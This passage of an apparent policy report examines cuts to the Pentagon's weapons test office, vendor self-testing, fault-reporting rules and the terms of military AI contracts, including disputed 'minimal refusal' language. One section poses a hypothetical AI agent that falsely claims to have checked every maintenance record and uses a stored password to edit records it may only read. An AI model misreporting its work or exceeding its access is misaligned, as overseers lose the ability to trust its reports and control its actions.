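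The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Staff said that some programs had ended or merged with others, and that the office had decided it no longer needed to watch some of the rest. The remaining staff told auditors that they had more programs than before, programs in fields they didn't know, or both. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that they thought this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the Pentagon stopped a support contract.

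Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross said the cuts to the Pentagon's test office put oversight of about $74.5 billion in spending at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). In August 2026 lawmakers complained that the Pentagon still hadn't produced any analysis to justify the cuts, and that all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. Without those reports, the public and rival vendors have a harder time learning that a system failed. The critics are Democrats attacking a Republican administration, but GAO, which is nonpartisan, found much the same loss of capacity.

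The office has recovered a little. The staffing breakdown in the GAO audit adds up to 45 civilian posts in January 2026, up from 30 in June 2025. The defense act for 2026 told the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job. As of June 2026, the office was still studying how many people it needed. It had also missed a deadline to tell Congress how the reorganization had affected testing, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

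These cuts probably matter most for AI built into weapons. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $200 million, below the spending level at which a program normally counts as major and the law requires the office to oversee it. Fast-track programs can also escape oversight. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programs on one rapid development path, and staff feared that the services might use that path to avoid testing. The GAO breakdown lists teams for air, naval, land, space and cyber systems, but none for AI.

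### The case for letting vendors test

Hegseth has good reason to complain about speed. Major weapons programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver anything usable, according to GAO. The Space Force spent over 13 years and more than $7 billion on control software for GPS satellites before giving up in April 2026. Soldiers waiting for a better system have to use a worse one, which can also get them killed. If a new model produces fewer made-up positions than the old one, a six-month test before release leaves soldiers with the old model's errors for six more months.

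Vendors are also better placed to find some faults. A lab can run far more tests than a program office and can examine what happens inside its model. Anthropic's investigators produced the 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 using tools that read the model's internal states, so a tester who saw only prompts and answers couldn't have produced it.

A 2025 Senate bill described by Toh and Gledhill proposed an alternative test path that would rely substantially on companies to test their own products. Toh and Gledhill objected that this would blur the line between developmental and operational testing, so that officials would struggle to tell a fixable setback from a failed idea.

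Speed doesn't require leaving the testing to vendors, however. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) also supports faster testing, but recommends bringing in the government's testers earlier, testing in repeated short rounds and listening to users throughout. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of the report's 13 recommendations and partly with five. Government testers could work similarly with a lab, trying each version while the lab can still change it.

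In the model, a lab's own tests are part of looking, and they don't raise p, the chance that the Pentagon finds a fault without the lab's help. If the Pentagon leaves testing to the lab, p falls to the chance that users or whistleblowers notice the fault, and the lab has less reason to test thoroughly. The lab could still run most of the tests if the Pentagon chose some of them, repeated a random sample and saw all the results, including the bad ones. This would be close to what SUBSAFE does with welds. The Pentagon would need a contract that gave it those rights.

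## What vendors must report and what reporting costs them

The Pentagon will miss some faults in testing, so it relies partly on vendors to report them. In the incentive model, vendors report faults only if they lose less by doing so than by staying silent. Federal purchasing rules already push vendors to report three kinds of problems.

| | Fraud and overpayments | Cyber incidents | Counterfeit and defective parts |
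|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Credible evidence of certain federal crimes, false claims or a significant overpayment | An incident affecting a vendor's unclassified system that holds sensitive defense information | A part may be counterfeit, or a widely used part has a serious defect |
| Deadline | "Timely," with no number of days | 72 hours after discovery | 60 days after the vendor learns of the problem or has reason to suspect it |
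| Penalty for silence | Suspension or debarment | Ordinary contract remedies, and possibly a false claims case | The same, plus the cost of replacing counterfeit electronics |
| Protection for the reporter | Possibly lower damages, and credit in a debarment decision | The report alone doesn't count as proof of poor security | No civil liability for reporting counterfeit electronics, if the vendor made a reasonable effort to check |

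These duties come with ordinary defense contracts. A lab working under an other transaction agreement, like Anthropic's, mainly has the reporting duties it negotiated, although the False Claims Act still applies to its bills.

### Fraud and overpayments

Until 2008, contractors could generally choose whether to report suspected fraud. The Justice Department asked for a stricter rule in 2007, complaining that few contractors had accepted the Pentagon's invitation to report voluntarily. The new rule, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Acquisition Regulation; FAR Case 2007-006, Contractor Business Ethics Compliance Program* (2008), required disclosure on contracts worth more than $5 million and lasting more than 120 days. Its drafters called this a "sea change," according to a client note from the law firm Jackson Kelly, *Government Contractors to Face Tough New Mandatory Disclosure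 Requirements* (2008).

The contractor must report in writing to the agency's inspector general and send the contracting officer a copy. Until three years after the final payment on the contract, the contractor can be suspended or debarred for not reporting.

The rule doesn't define "timely." JD Supra's *DOJ Signals Renewed Focus* explains that a failure to disclose evidence counts as knowing only once the contractor has decided the evidence is credible. This gives an honest company time to investigate a rumor, but it also favors a company that never investigates. The rule partly makes up for this by requiring contractors to run internal controls that detect misconduct, but it exempts small businesses and sellers of commercial products from that requirement. A lab selling the Pentagon its ordinary commercial model would have to report fraud it knew about, but this rule wouldn't require it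 to have a system for detecting fraud.

Under the False Claims Act, a company can pay as little as double damages instead of triple if it tells the government everything it knows about a false claim within 30 days of learning of it, cooperates fully, and comes forward before it knows of any investigation. A company that overbilled the Pentagon by $1 million would owe at least $2 million if it reported and $3 million if someone else exposed it. On damages alone, reporting is therefore cheaper only if the chance of exposure is above two in three. When exposure is less likely, fear of debarment has to provide the rest of the incentive to report, but Boeing's experience suggests that large suppliers may not fear it much.

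The FAR rewrite doesn't seem to have weakened the duty to disclose. The Pentagon began using revised debarment rules on February 17, 2026, under its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9* (2026). The National Law Review still describes the duty in much the same terms as the 2008 rule.

### Cyber incidents

Defense contracts that involve sensitive but unclassified information normally include a clause called *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024). A vendor that discovers a cyber incident has 72 hours to report it. It must also work out what the incident exposed and keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days in case the Pentagon wants to examine them. Subcontractors that handle the same information have the same duty, but contracts solely for off-the-shelf products are exempt.

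The clause sets no penalty of its own for failing to report, but it does come with some protection for vendors that report. Under *Subpart 204.73* of the Pentagon's supplement to the FAR, a reported incident "shall not, by itself, be interpreted as evidence" of inadequate security. Before judging whether the vendor complied, the contracting officer must consult the Pentagon's cybersecurity staff and consider the vendor's security as a whole. The government must also protect any trade secrets in the report, though it can share the report with investigators.

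This protection recognizes that a careful company can still get hacked. But it doesn't oblige the officer to renew the contract.

The rewrite has also kept the 72-hour clause so far. The Department of Defense's July 2026 memo, *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40*, still directs officials to require compliance with it. According to Summit 7's *The End of SPRS Scores*, the rewrite dropped an older duty to post a basic security self-assessment because a newer self-assessment had made it redundant.

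### Counterfeit and defective parts

In 2012 a Senate investigation described about 1,800 suspected cases of counterfeit electronics in the defense supply chain. Companies hadn't reported most of them to the database that government and industry use to warn each other. Congress had already required reporting in the defense act for that year. A FAR clause adopted in 2019 extended the duty to other counterfeit items and to serious defects in parts with more than one use.

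A vendor normally has to cover the cost of replacing counterfeit electronics. Under the rules before the rewrite, it could charge the Pentagon if it had an approved system for detecting counterfeits, had bought the part from a permitted source and had reported the problem within 60 days. This gave vendors a more direct financial reason to look for bad parts and report them than the fraud and cyber rules offer for problems in those areas.

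### A model that lies or oversteps

Suppose a lab runs an AI agent that sorts maintenance records for Army vehicles. One day the agent tells an officer that it has checked every record when it has skipped half. Another day it finds a stored password and uses it to edit records it is only allowed to read, because this lets it finish sooner. Neither incident involves an outside intruder or a lie by anyone at the lab.

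Neither incident is fraud by the lab, but either could lead to it. If the contract requires the agent to report its work accurately, and the lab learns that the agent doesn't but keeps billing as though it did, the bills may be false claims, which the lab would have to disclose. If the contract doesn't require accurate reports, the lab has a much stronger case for staying silent.

The cyber clause probably covers the edited records. It defines an incident as "actions taken through the use of computer networks" that harm or could harm a system or its information, and doesn't require the actor to be hostile or even human. Its definition of a compromise includes unintentional changes that break a system's security policy. It's less clear whether the clause covers the false statement. A lawyer could argue that the statement damaged the Army's information, but a lab could reasonably reply that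 the clause is about security and that a wrong answer is a quality problem.

The duty to report also depends on where the agent runs. The clause mainly covers unclassified systems that a contractor owns or that someone operates for it. If the same agent edited the same records on the Army's own network, the lab would usually not have to report it under this clause. The main exception is work the Pentagon has designated as critical to moving or supplying its forces.

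The rule on defective parts covers defects likely to create unsafe conditions, but a part counts as defective only if it fails to meet the contract's requirements. The duty concerns items that a contractor has bought to pass on to the government, so it fits Palantir delivering Claude better than Anthropic selling it directly. In either case, contracts for commercial products don't include the clause.

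A lab could see its model deceive a soldier and have no duty to tell the Pentagon. In *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, Schoemaker (2024) partly explained this by noting that cyber incidents usually involve someone attacking a system, whereas an AI system can cause harm while doing its intended job. He recommended that federal contracts require vendors to report AI incidents as well as cyber incidents.

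Without a duty to report, the lab also lacks the protection that comes with one. If it voluntarily reports deception by its model, no rule bars the contracting officer from treating the report as proof that the model is bad. The program office decides the consequences, and the lab has to guess them before it reports.

### Vendors that graded their own security

The Pentagon has already tried relying on technology vendors to report their own weaknesses. From the end of 2017, the 72-hour clause required contractors to meet the 110 security requirements of a federal standard, NIST SP 800-171, on systems holding sensitive information, and at first contractors attested to their own compliance.

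A 2019 audit of nine contractors found that they lacked many of the controls, including some of the most basic, as Schoemaker recounts. A 2022 Pentagon report on audits of 117 suppliers identified hundreds of unmet requirements. In a survey of 300 suppliers that year, 70% said they complied, but only 13% met the minimum requirements.

The audits are better evidence than the survey, though they covered a small fraction of the tens of thousands of suppliers, and auditors may have picked companies they were worried about. "Hundreds" of gaps among 117 companies could mean only a few at each. Still, a large share of suppliers seem to have claimed more than they had done.

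A company that graded itself too generously may have been dishonest, but a small manufacturer might also have misunderstood the technical requirements. In either case, the company had little reason to check its work, because the Pentagon seldom inspected and a more careful assessment could only have lowered the grade.

In January 2021 MORSECORP, a contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 to the Pentagon, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant who had checked the score told the company that it was really −142. The difference was 246 points, more than three-quarters of the scale.

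MORSECORP didn't correct the score until June 2023, 11 months after hearing from the consultant and three months after receiving a government subpoena. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle a False Claims Act case, according to *Defense Contractor MORSECORP, Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts. The company's head of security, Kevin Berich, had brought the case, according to Foley's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*, and his share of the settlement was $851,000.

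The facts that MORSECORP admitted don't show whether the original 104 was a lie or a bad mistake. But from July 2022 the company had a professional's opinion that the Pentagon was relying on a wildly wrong number, and it concealed this by leaving the number in place, whatever its reason.

It isn't clear how an honest correction would have affected MORSECORP. The rules required contracting officers to check that a vendor had posted a score but didn't set a minimum, so a score of −142 wouldn't automatically have disqualified the company. However, its contracts required it to implement every control, so posting that score would have meant admitting a serious breach while asking for more work.

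This was the first such settlement based on a contractor's failure to update its score after an outside assessment, according to Crowell's *For Better or MORSE* (2025). Other contractors could learn from it to correct a bad score quickly. A more cynical contractor might decide not to hire a consultant, so that it could deny having ignored an assessment. That would be risky, since MORSECORP also settled over security failures that began in 2018, long before its consultant arrived.

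### Outside certification, on hold

The Pentagon responded to bad self-assessments with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a program that would have outside assessors check many contractors before they could win work. Its first version would have covered more than 220,000 companies. After contractors and some officials objected, the Pentagon cut the number facing outside checks to about 78,000.

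The program's first phase began in November 2025 and relied mostly on self-assessments. The second phase, due in November 2026, would have greatly expanded the use of outside certification. The Pentagon suspended it on July 13, 2026, in a memo that also told contracting officers to remove the suspended requirements from existing contracts. Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* that industry executives had warned the rule was pushing small suppliers out of military work.

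The complaint about cost is partly justified. The Small Business Administration, which represents small firms within the government, estimated that compliance costs about $593,800 for a small company that needs an outside assessment and $388,600 for one that can assess itself, according to Troutman (2026). A company that assesses itself would therefore still pay about 65% as much, so most of the cost seems to come from the security work itself. If a company saves much more than 35% by assessing itself, it may not be doing all of that work.

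SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that the Pentagon is relying on self-assessments and some government-led checks while the pause lasts. More than 1,100 companies and others sent comments, and over half supported the pause. Companies that would have to pay had an obvious reason to support it. Arrington (2026), in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, argued against loosening the standard, though she is a former Pentagon technology chief who helped create the program.

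In late October a task force outlined short- and medium-term reforms, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Outside certification was still on hold in early November. The Pentagon is again relying mainly on contractors to assess their own compliance, nearly nine years after the standard's first deadline.

AI vendors would be harder to certify, because assessors would have no equivalent of the 110 security requirements to check. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, has complained that CMMC focuses too much on a company's security at a single moment. That would be a bigger problem with AI models, because labs keep replacing them. But only a few frontier labs sell to the Pentagon, so checking all of them closely would cost far less than checking 78,000 suppliers.

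### What pilots get for reporting

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, took over receiving the reports. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing what they learn, and they have now received more than two million reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and others.

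Pilots who file reports also get limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record it, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their license if the pilot reported it to NASA within 10 days. The violation must have been accidental, and the pilot must have had no other on record in the previous five years. The immunity doesn't cover crimes, accidents or conduct that shows a pilot isn't competent to fly.

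The number of reports shows that people will describe their own mistakes when they risk little by doing so. It doesn't show how many crashes the reporting scheme has prevented, since flying became safer for many other reasons over the same decades. Researchers also can't use the reports to count how often a mistake happens, because pilots choose what to send in.

A lab couldn't get the same anonymity as a pilot. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, but if only three labs supply models to a military platform, officials could probably guess which one sent a report. NASA's scheme also mostly protects individuals, so it would be a better model for engineers who want to report a fault than for the company that employs them.

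### What polluters get for reporting

Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 1995 audit policy, a company that discovers it has broken an environmental law can avoid the part of the fine that reflects the violation's seriousness. It must disclose the violation within 21 days of discovering it, generally fix it within 60 days, and take steps to prevent a repeat. The EPA can still make the company hand over any money it saved by breaking the law.

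The policy also rewards companies for looking for violations. A company that discovers one through a regular audit or a similar system can have that part of the fine waived entirely, while a company that finds one by chance gets only a 75% reduction. A similar rule for the drone lab would let it keep its whole contract if its own tests revealed the invented positions, but lose a small part of it if an engineer happened to notice them.

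Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, asked whether companies that reported their own violations became more careful. They compared facilities that had disclosed violations under the EPA's policy with similar facilities that hadn't, before and after the disclosures. Regulators later scrutinized the disclosing facilities less. Those facilities also improved their legal compliance and environmental performance relative to the others, so the regulators' trust seems to have been reasonable.

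But facilities decided for themselves whether to disclose. A new manager who wanted to clean up a plant might have both reported its old violations and fixed its equipment, in which case the plant would have improved even without the EPA's policy. Comparing similar facilities reduces this problem, but it can't account for managers' intentions.

The reports may also have left out the worst problems. In a separate study, Pfaff and Sanchirico found that companies using the policy mostly disclosed minor violations, often failures to file paperwork. A lab with the same kind of immunity might report dozens of small errors and keep quiet about the one that would alarm the Pentagon.

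Two other studies by Short and Toffel suggest that leniency works best alongside inspections. In the 2008 study, facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if they had immunity for what they reported. In the 2010 study, which used data from 1993 to 2003, industrial facilities were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators watched them closely. They were less likely to do so if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment or if they had poor records.

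These results fit the incentive model, but they also suggest that it matters how a vendor comes to make its promise. If the Pentagon threatened to exclude a lab unless it agreed to report faults, the lab might agree and then do the minimum.

### Whether leniency excuses carelessness

The limits on immunity partly address critics' concern that leniency in these schemes makes companies less careful. A pilot who deliberately breaks a rule doesn't get immunity by reporting it to NASA. A polluter can't use the EPA's policy for a violation that caused serious harm, for the same violation at the same site twice in three years, or for a problem it disclosed only after an inspector arrived.

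The exclusion of serious harm is harder to apply to military AI. After a plane crash, investigators will usually find out what happened whether or not the pilot reports it, so the FAA loses little by refusing immunity. If a model made up a position and soldiers fired on the wrong vehicle as a result, investigators might never trace the error to the model. Denying leniency would discourage the reports the Pentagon most needs, but an automatic pardon would let a lab skip an obvious test and contribute to a death without penalty.

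As a compromise, the Pentagon could promise not to count the lab's disclosure against it, as the cyber rules do, but still penalize the lab if investigators found that it had ignored an obvious risk. The lab would then have less reason to hide an incident, though it would still worry about what the investigation might find.

The Pentagon would also find it harder than the EPA to keep a promise of leniency. If the EPA waives a fine, the company knows it. The Pentagon is a customer, so it can punish a lab by buying from someone else the next year. A lab that lost its contract after reporting a fault might never learn whether the report was the reason, and neither might other labs deciding whether to report their own faults.

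## What the labs' military contracts ask of them

A lab may never learn why the Pentagon stopped buying from it, but it can read what its contract requires. Those terms are a first test of the fourth premise, that the buyer punishes unsafe performance.

A military buyer might call the drone lab's product unreliable for any of these reasons:

- **Error:** the model reports a vehicle where there is none.
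- **Refusal:** an officer asks where the vehicles are, and the model replies that it can't help with military targeting.
- **Vendor limits:** the lab's usage policy, a list of uses that its customers agree to avoid, rules out targeting, whether or not the model would go along with it.

Reducing errors can increase refusals. The obvious way to stop the model from inventing positions when the video feed drops out is to train it to decline to give one. Suppose the feed drops out in 2% of requests and the model makes no other mistakes. The training would then replace a 2% error rate with a 2% refusal rate. A buyer that counts errors would see an improvement, while one that counts refusals would think the model had got worse.

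### The 2025 agreements

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The labs were to develop "agentic AI workflows," in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of only answering a question. OpenAI's award was first announced that June, and both it and Anthropic's are "other transaction" agreements for prototypes.

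The announced ceiling may greatly overstate what the labs stood to lose. HigherGov, a website that tracks federal contracts, lists the potential value of OpenAI's agreement as $1,999,999, about 1% of that ceiling, though this may be only the money committed so far. Even when the drone lab could repair its model quietly, it looked for faults only if the contract was worth more than $75 million, so a $2 million contract would give it almost no reason to look.

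The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract records, many of them heavily redacted, that the news site obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. These records are the best evidence of what the agreements require. All four labs agreed to brief the Pentagon on how their models perform, comment on its AI strategy and take part in tabletop exercises. Google was also to lead seminars on "responsible AI." In return, the Pentagon could give the labs benchmark data for military tasks, which might help them find faults that ordinary tests miss.

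The closest thing to a safety deliverable is a series of "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises," in which the labs predict dangers from AI models expected soon. A lab could do this without mentioning a fault in the model it has already delivered. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that letting companies report on the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. She said their forecasts so far had offered little evidence and had tended to stress risks that serve the companies, such as an AI arms race. Still, a lab that wants to mention a fault can easily do so at its regular briefings.

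The Intercept's reporting doesn't mention any duty to notify the Pentagon of incidents or any terms for ending the agreements. Both could be in the redacted text.

### Hegseth's AI strategy

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out new priorities for buying AI in a memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). He gave officials 180 days, or until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This language lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, even if the vendor's policy forbids it. He also told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." Tillipman thinks this second instruction covers technical safeguards as well as contract terms, because a model trained to refuse a lawful request also limits what the military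 can do.

Hegseth made speed a "primary procurement criterion" for future models and wanted vendors' latest models in military use within 30 days of public release. A lab that found a fault on day 20 and asked for a month to repair it would miss the target. But quick updates could also deliver repairs sooner, and a lab can test its model before releasing it. Faults that appear only on military systems would be harder to catch in time.

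The other primary criterion was a set of benchmarks for "model objectivity," which Hegseth linked to truthful answers and the absence of ideological "tuning." Depending on the questions, such benchmarks might catch a model that invents facts. Hegseth set no similar criterion for how often a model misidentifies a vehicle or exceeds its instructions. But he said funding decisions should depend mainly on how much people use an AI system and how it affects their missions, so a model that kept failing in the field might lose funding.

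He wrote that because military AI is a race, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He could be right in many cases, since a useful but flawed tool may save more lives than it takes. But he also listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements that aren't set by law. With less testing, the Pentagon would find it harder to tell which flawed tools were worth having.

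A buyer that tolerates imperfect alignment affects a lab in much the same way as a buyer that can't do without the lab. The lab can safely report the faults it knows about but has little reason to look for others.

### Agreements for classified networks

The Pentagon next sought to put the labs' models on its classified networks. Anthropic wouldn't agree without limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon excluded it. OpenAI signed an amended agreement on February 27. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, which DW listed as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up that makes open-source AI. Oracle later joined them, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*.

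The Pentagon said the tools were for "lawful operational use." The Decoder guessed that the other companies had accepted the same terms as OpenAI. One unnamed company said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* (2026). The Pentagon didn't disclose what it was paying, and an official told the Miami Herald that some companies had not yet received formal contracts.

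OpenAI's February 27 amendment is the only agreement for classified networks among the records The Intercept obtained. It lets OpenAI place its engineers with military units, including combatant commands. Engineers working alongside users may hear about wrong answers that would otherwise never reach the lab. The amendment also has a section called "System Oversight," which the government fully redacted. The records released for Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements, so its absence proves little.

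### The clause on refusals

One of the released documents, amendment P00003 to OpenAI's agreement, has a section on testing and refining the company's models. It describes "OpenAI Mission Models" as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates." The records don't specify which requests the Pentagon had in mind.

OpenAI denied agreeing to this. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, said the document looked like an early draft from the Pentagon, and that OpenAI had rejected the language and the Pentagon had removed it. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, the site had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was labeled a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, told the site hours later to disregard that, and said days afterward that it wasn't the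 final text. A separate form, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded version of P00003 that day, but that version may not have contained this wording.

The Pentagon's spokesman said the phrase doesn't appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI, which leaves open whether an earlier one contained it. The February 27 amendment has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted all its text. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it isn't a disinterested party. Whatever OpenAI signed, its explanation implies that the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses.

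### OpenAI's published terms

OpenAI published parts of its classified-network agreement in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added more on March 2. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes," but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Read alone, this limit would weaken if the Pentagon loosened its policy. OpenAI says later changes wouldn't matter because the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today." In the published excerpt, however, only the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has a version date. Tillipman says outsiders need the full text to judge how the contract would freeze the rules.

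The March addition prohibits anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. If an analyst asked the model to map a foreign militia's contacts and the answer included profiles of 40 Americans, the Pentagon could say that it never set out to monitor them. Tillipman warns that the word "intentionally" could nullify the prohibition unless the contract defines surveillance broadly enough to cover foreseeable side effects.

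These limits mostly concern what the Pentagon does with the model, and a model that invents vehicle positions wouldn't breach them. The one published sentence about errors repeats a Pentagon policy that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must be rigorously tested before deployment. It doesn't specify what happens to OpenAI if its model performs badly.

OpenAI's technical safeguards may matter more than the wording of its contract. The company says it runs the model in the cloud, keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack (the filters and monitors around the model), and has security-cleared staff involved, including safety researchers. If this works as described, OpenAI can notice faults in use that Anthropic would have missed because it couldn't see the military's prompts. OpenAI might also be able to fix some of them quietly. But the published terms don't require it to tell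 the Pentagon what it finds.

It is uncertain how long these safeguards would survive a conflict with the Pentagon. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, February 2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted "all lawful uses" on GenAI.mil, its unclassified platform, which would stop OpenAI from restricting use for moral or technical reasons. Tillipman asks which term would prevail if the safety stack blocked something lawful. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he hoped its models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them." He also expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. A lab with such a competitor has a reason to reduce refusals even if its contract doesn't mention them.

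OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the government broke the terms. It hasn't said when the Pentagon could terminate it, which matters most for contract loss.

### The clause for civilian agencies

Drafts of a General Services Administration (GSA) clause are public, which makes the clause easier to examine. The March 2026 draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government a license for "any lawful Government purpose." It also barred AI systems from refusing to produce output because of a vendor's "discretionary policies." The ban applied only to refusals based on vendor policy. The drone model could still decline to give a position when it had no video, because that refusal would come from missing data.

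*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that GSA dropped both terms in June after companies objected. The revised license covered only the work defined in each contract. GSA also added some protection for vendors accused of biased or untruthful output. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports that, under the revised draft, a vendor would owe the cost of removing its system only if it had received specific written notice and failed to fix the problem.

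The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, as a class deviation, a change that GSA can apply before completing formal rulemaking. GSA also planned to add the clause to its main catalog of commercial contracts on November 6, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The clause covers GSA contracts in which the government buys a language model or a product built around one, and overrides conflicting vendor policies.

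The final clause addresses errors more fully than the known Pentagon terms do. It requires "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate, and it requires the model to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete. The drone model fails to do this when it invents a position. The government can run its own tests for truthfulness and safety. A vendor must also give notice within seven days of a material change that weakens safety guardrails or makes the model's output worse (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

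But the seven-day notice applies only to changes. If the drone model had invented positions since delivery, nothing would have changed, and the lab could argue that it had nothing to report. A separate duty to report material violations of the clause within 72 hours might apply, though a lab that had made reasonable efforts could deny any violation.

The government can also suspend a model "at any time." The June draft had allowed suspension until the vendor resolved "performance issues." By removing that condition, GSA made it easier to stop using a dangerous model quickly, but also easier to suspend a vendor over a refusal or a policy dispute. If GSA terminates an order for cause, the vendor's liability for removing the system can't exceed 25% of the order's value.

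### What the terms penalize

| | Error | Refusal | Vendor limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's memo | Accepts "imperfect alignment," but sets an objectivity benchmark | Disfavors refusals that come from a vendor's policy | Rules out limits on lawful use |
| Disputed OpenAI amendment | Includes testing, with no known pass mark | Asks for "minimal" rates | Unknown |
| OpenAI's published terms | Require testing of AI in autonomous systems | Let OpenAI keep its safeguards | Allow limits based on law and Pentagon policy |
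| GSA draft, March | Allows government tests and suspension | Bans refusals based on a vendor's policy | Overrides them |
| GSA clause, October | Allows tests and suspension, and requires notice if output gets worse | No known ban | Overrides conflicting policies |

The Pentagon's known contract terms are much more explicit about vendor limits and refusals than about errors. None sets a maximum error rate for a model. The Army's headset program had the same weakness.

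A lab could still lose business over errors. If soldiers noticed its model kept giving them wrong positions, the lab would probably not win a follow-on production award. The redacted sections may also contain performance standards. But a lab reading what is public would learn that restricting a lawful use is a clear way to lose the Pentagon's business, and would have to guess what happens if its model makes things up.

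The "any lawful use" term could also limit how a lab responds to a fault. The drone lab could warn the Pentagon not to use the model for targeting until the fault was repaired, but it couldn't insist. If the lab disabled targeting in the meantime, the Pentagon might treat this safety measure as a breach of contract.

### Why the military sees refusal as a safety problem

If a model refuses an order during an operation, soldiers may have no time to find another tool. When asked to help prioritize targets for drone strikes, the consumer version of ChatGPT replied that it couldn't. That is a sensible answer to a member of the public, but of little use to an air force. A refusal could also get someone killed when no targeting is involved. If a medic describes a casualty's symptoms and asks which nerve agent could have caused them, a model trained to avoid discussing chemical weapons might decline,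 and the delay could be as deadly as a wrong answer.

Vendor limits raise a similar worry, since a company might withdraw its model during an operation. Tillipman thinks the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms partly because they removed that risk. Defense officials were also angry that Anthropic could have any say over how the military used technology in its operations, according to Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026). They were angry partly because they saw Anthropic as leftist. But Khlaaf, who opposes weaker safeguards, also thinks private companies shouldn't make wartime decisions that are a state's responsibility.

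"Minimal refusal" need not mean a model with few or no safeguards, though Khlaaf thinks it probably does. A lab could train a model to answer the medic but decline to invent a position. The Pentagon would have to measure these behaviors separately, with one set of lawful requests the model should answer and another set it lacks the information to answer. A single refusal rate combines the two, and a lab trying to lower it might train the model to guess.

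Even a program office that cared equally about errors and refusals would get more complaints about refusals. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 10 requests and gives 50 wrong answers. If soldiers notice and report every refusal but only a tenth of the errors, the office gets 10 complaints about refusals and five about errors.

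## The exclusion of Anthropic in 2026

The Pentagon's known contract terms are stricter about the limits a vendor sets on use than about the vendor's errors, and the Pentagon acted on that preference in early 2026 by excluding Anthropic. No frontier lab has suffered a larger contract loss. The case is hard to reconcile with the fourth premise, that the buyer punishes unsafe performance, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its model had "exquisite capabilities" three days before he announced the exclusion.

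### From contract talks to a ban

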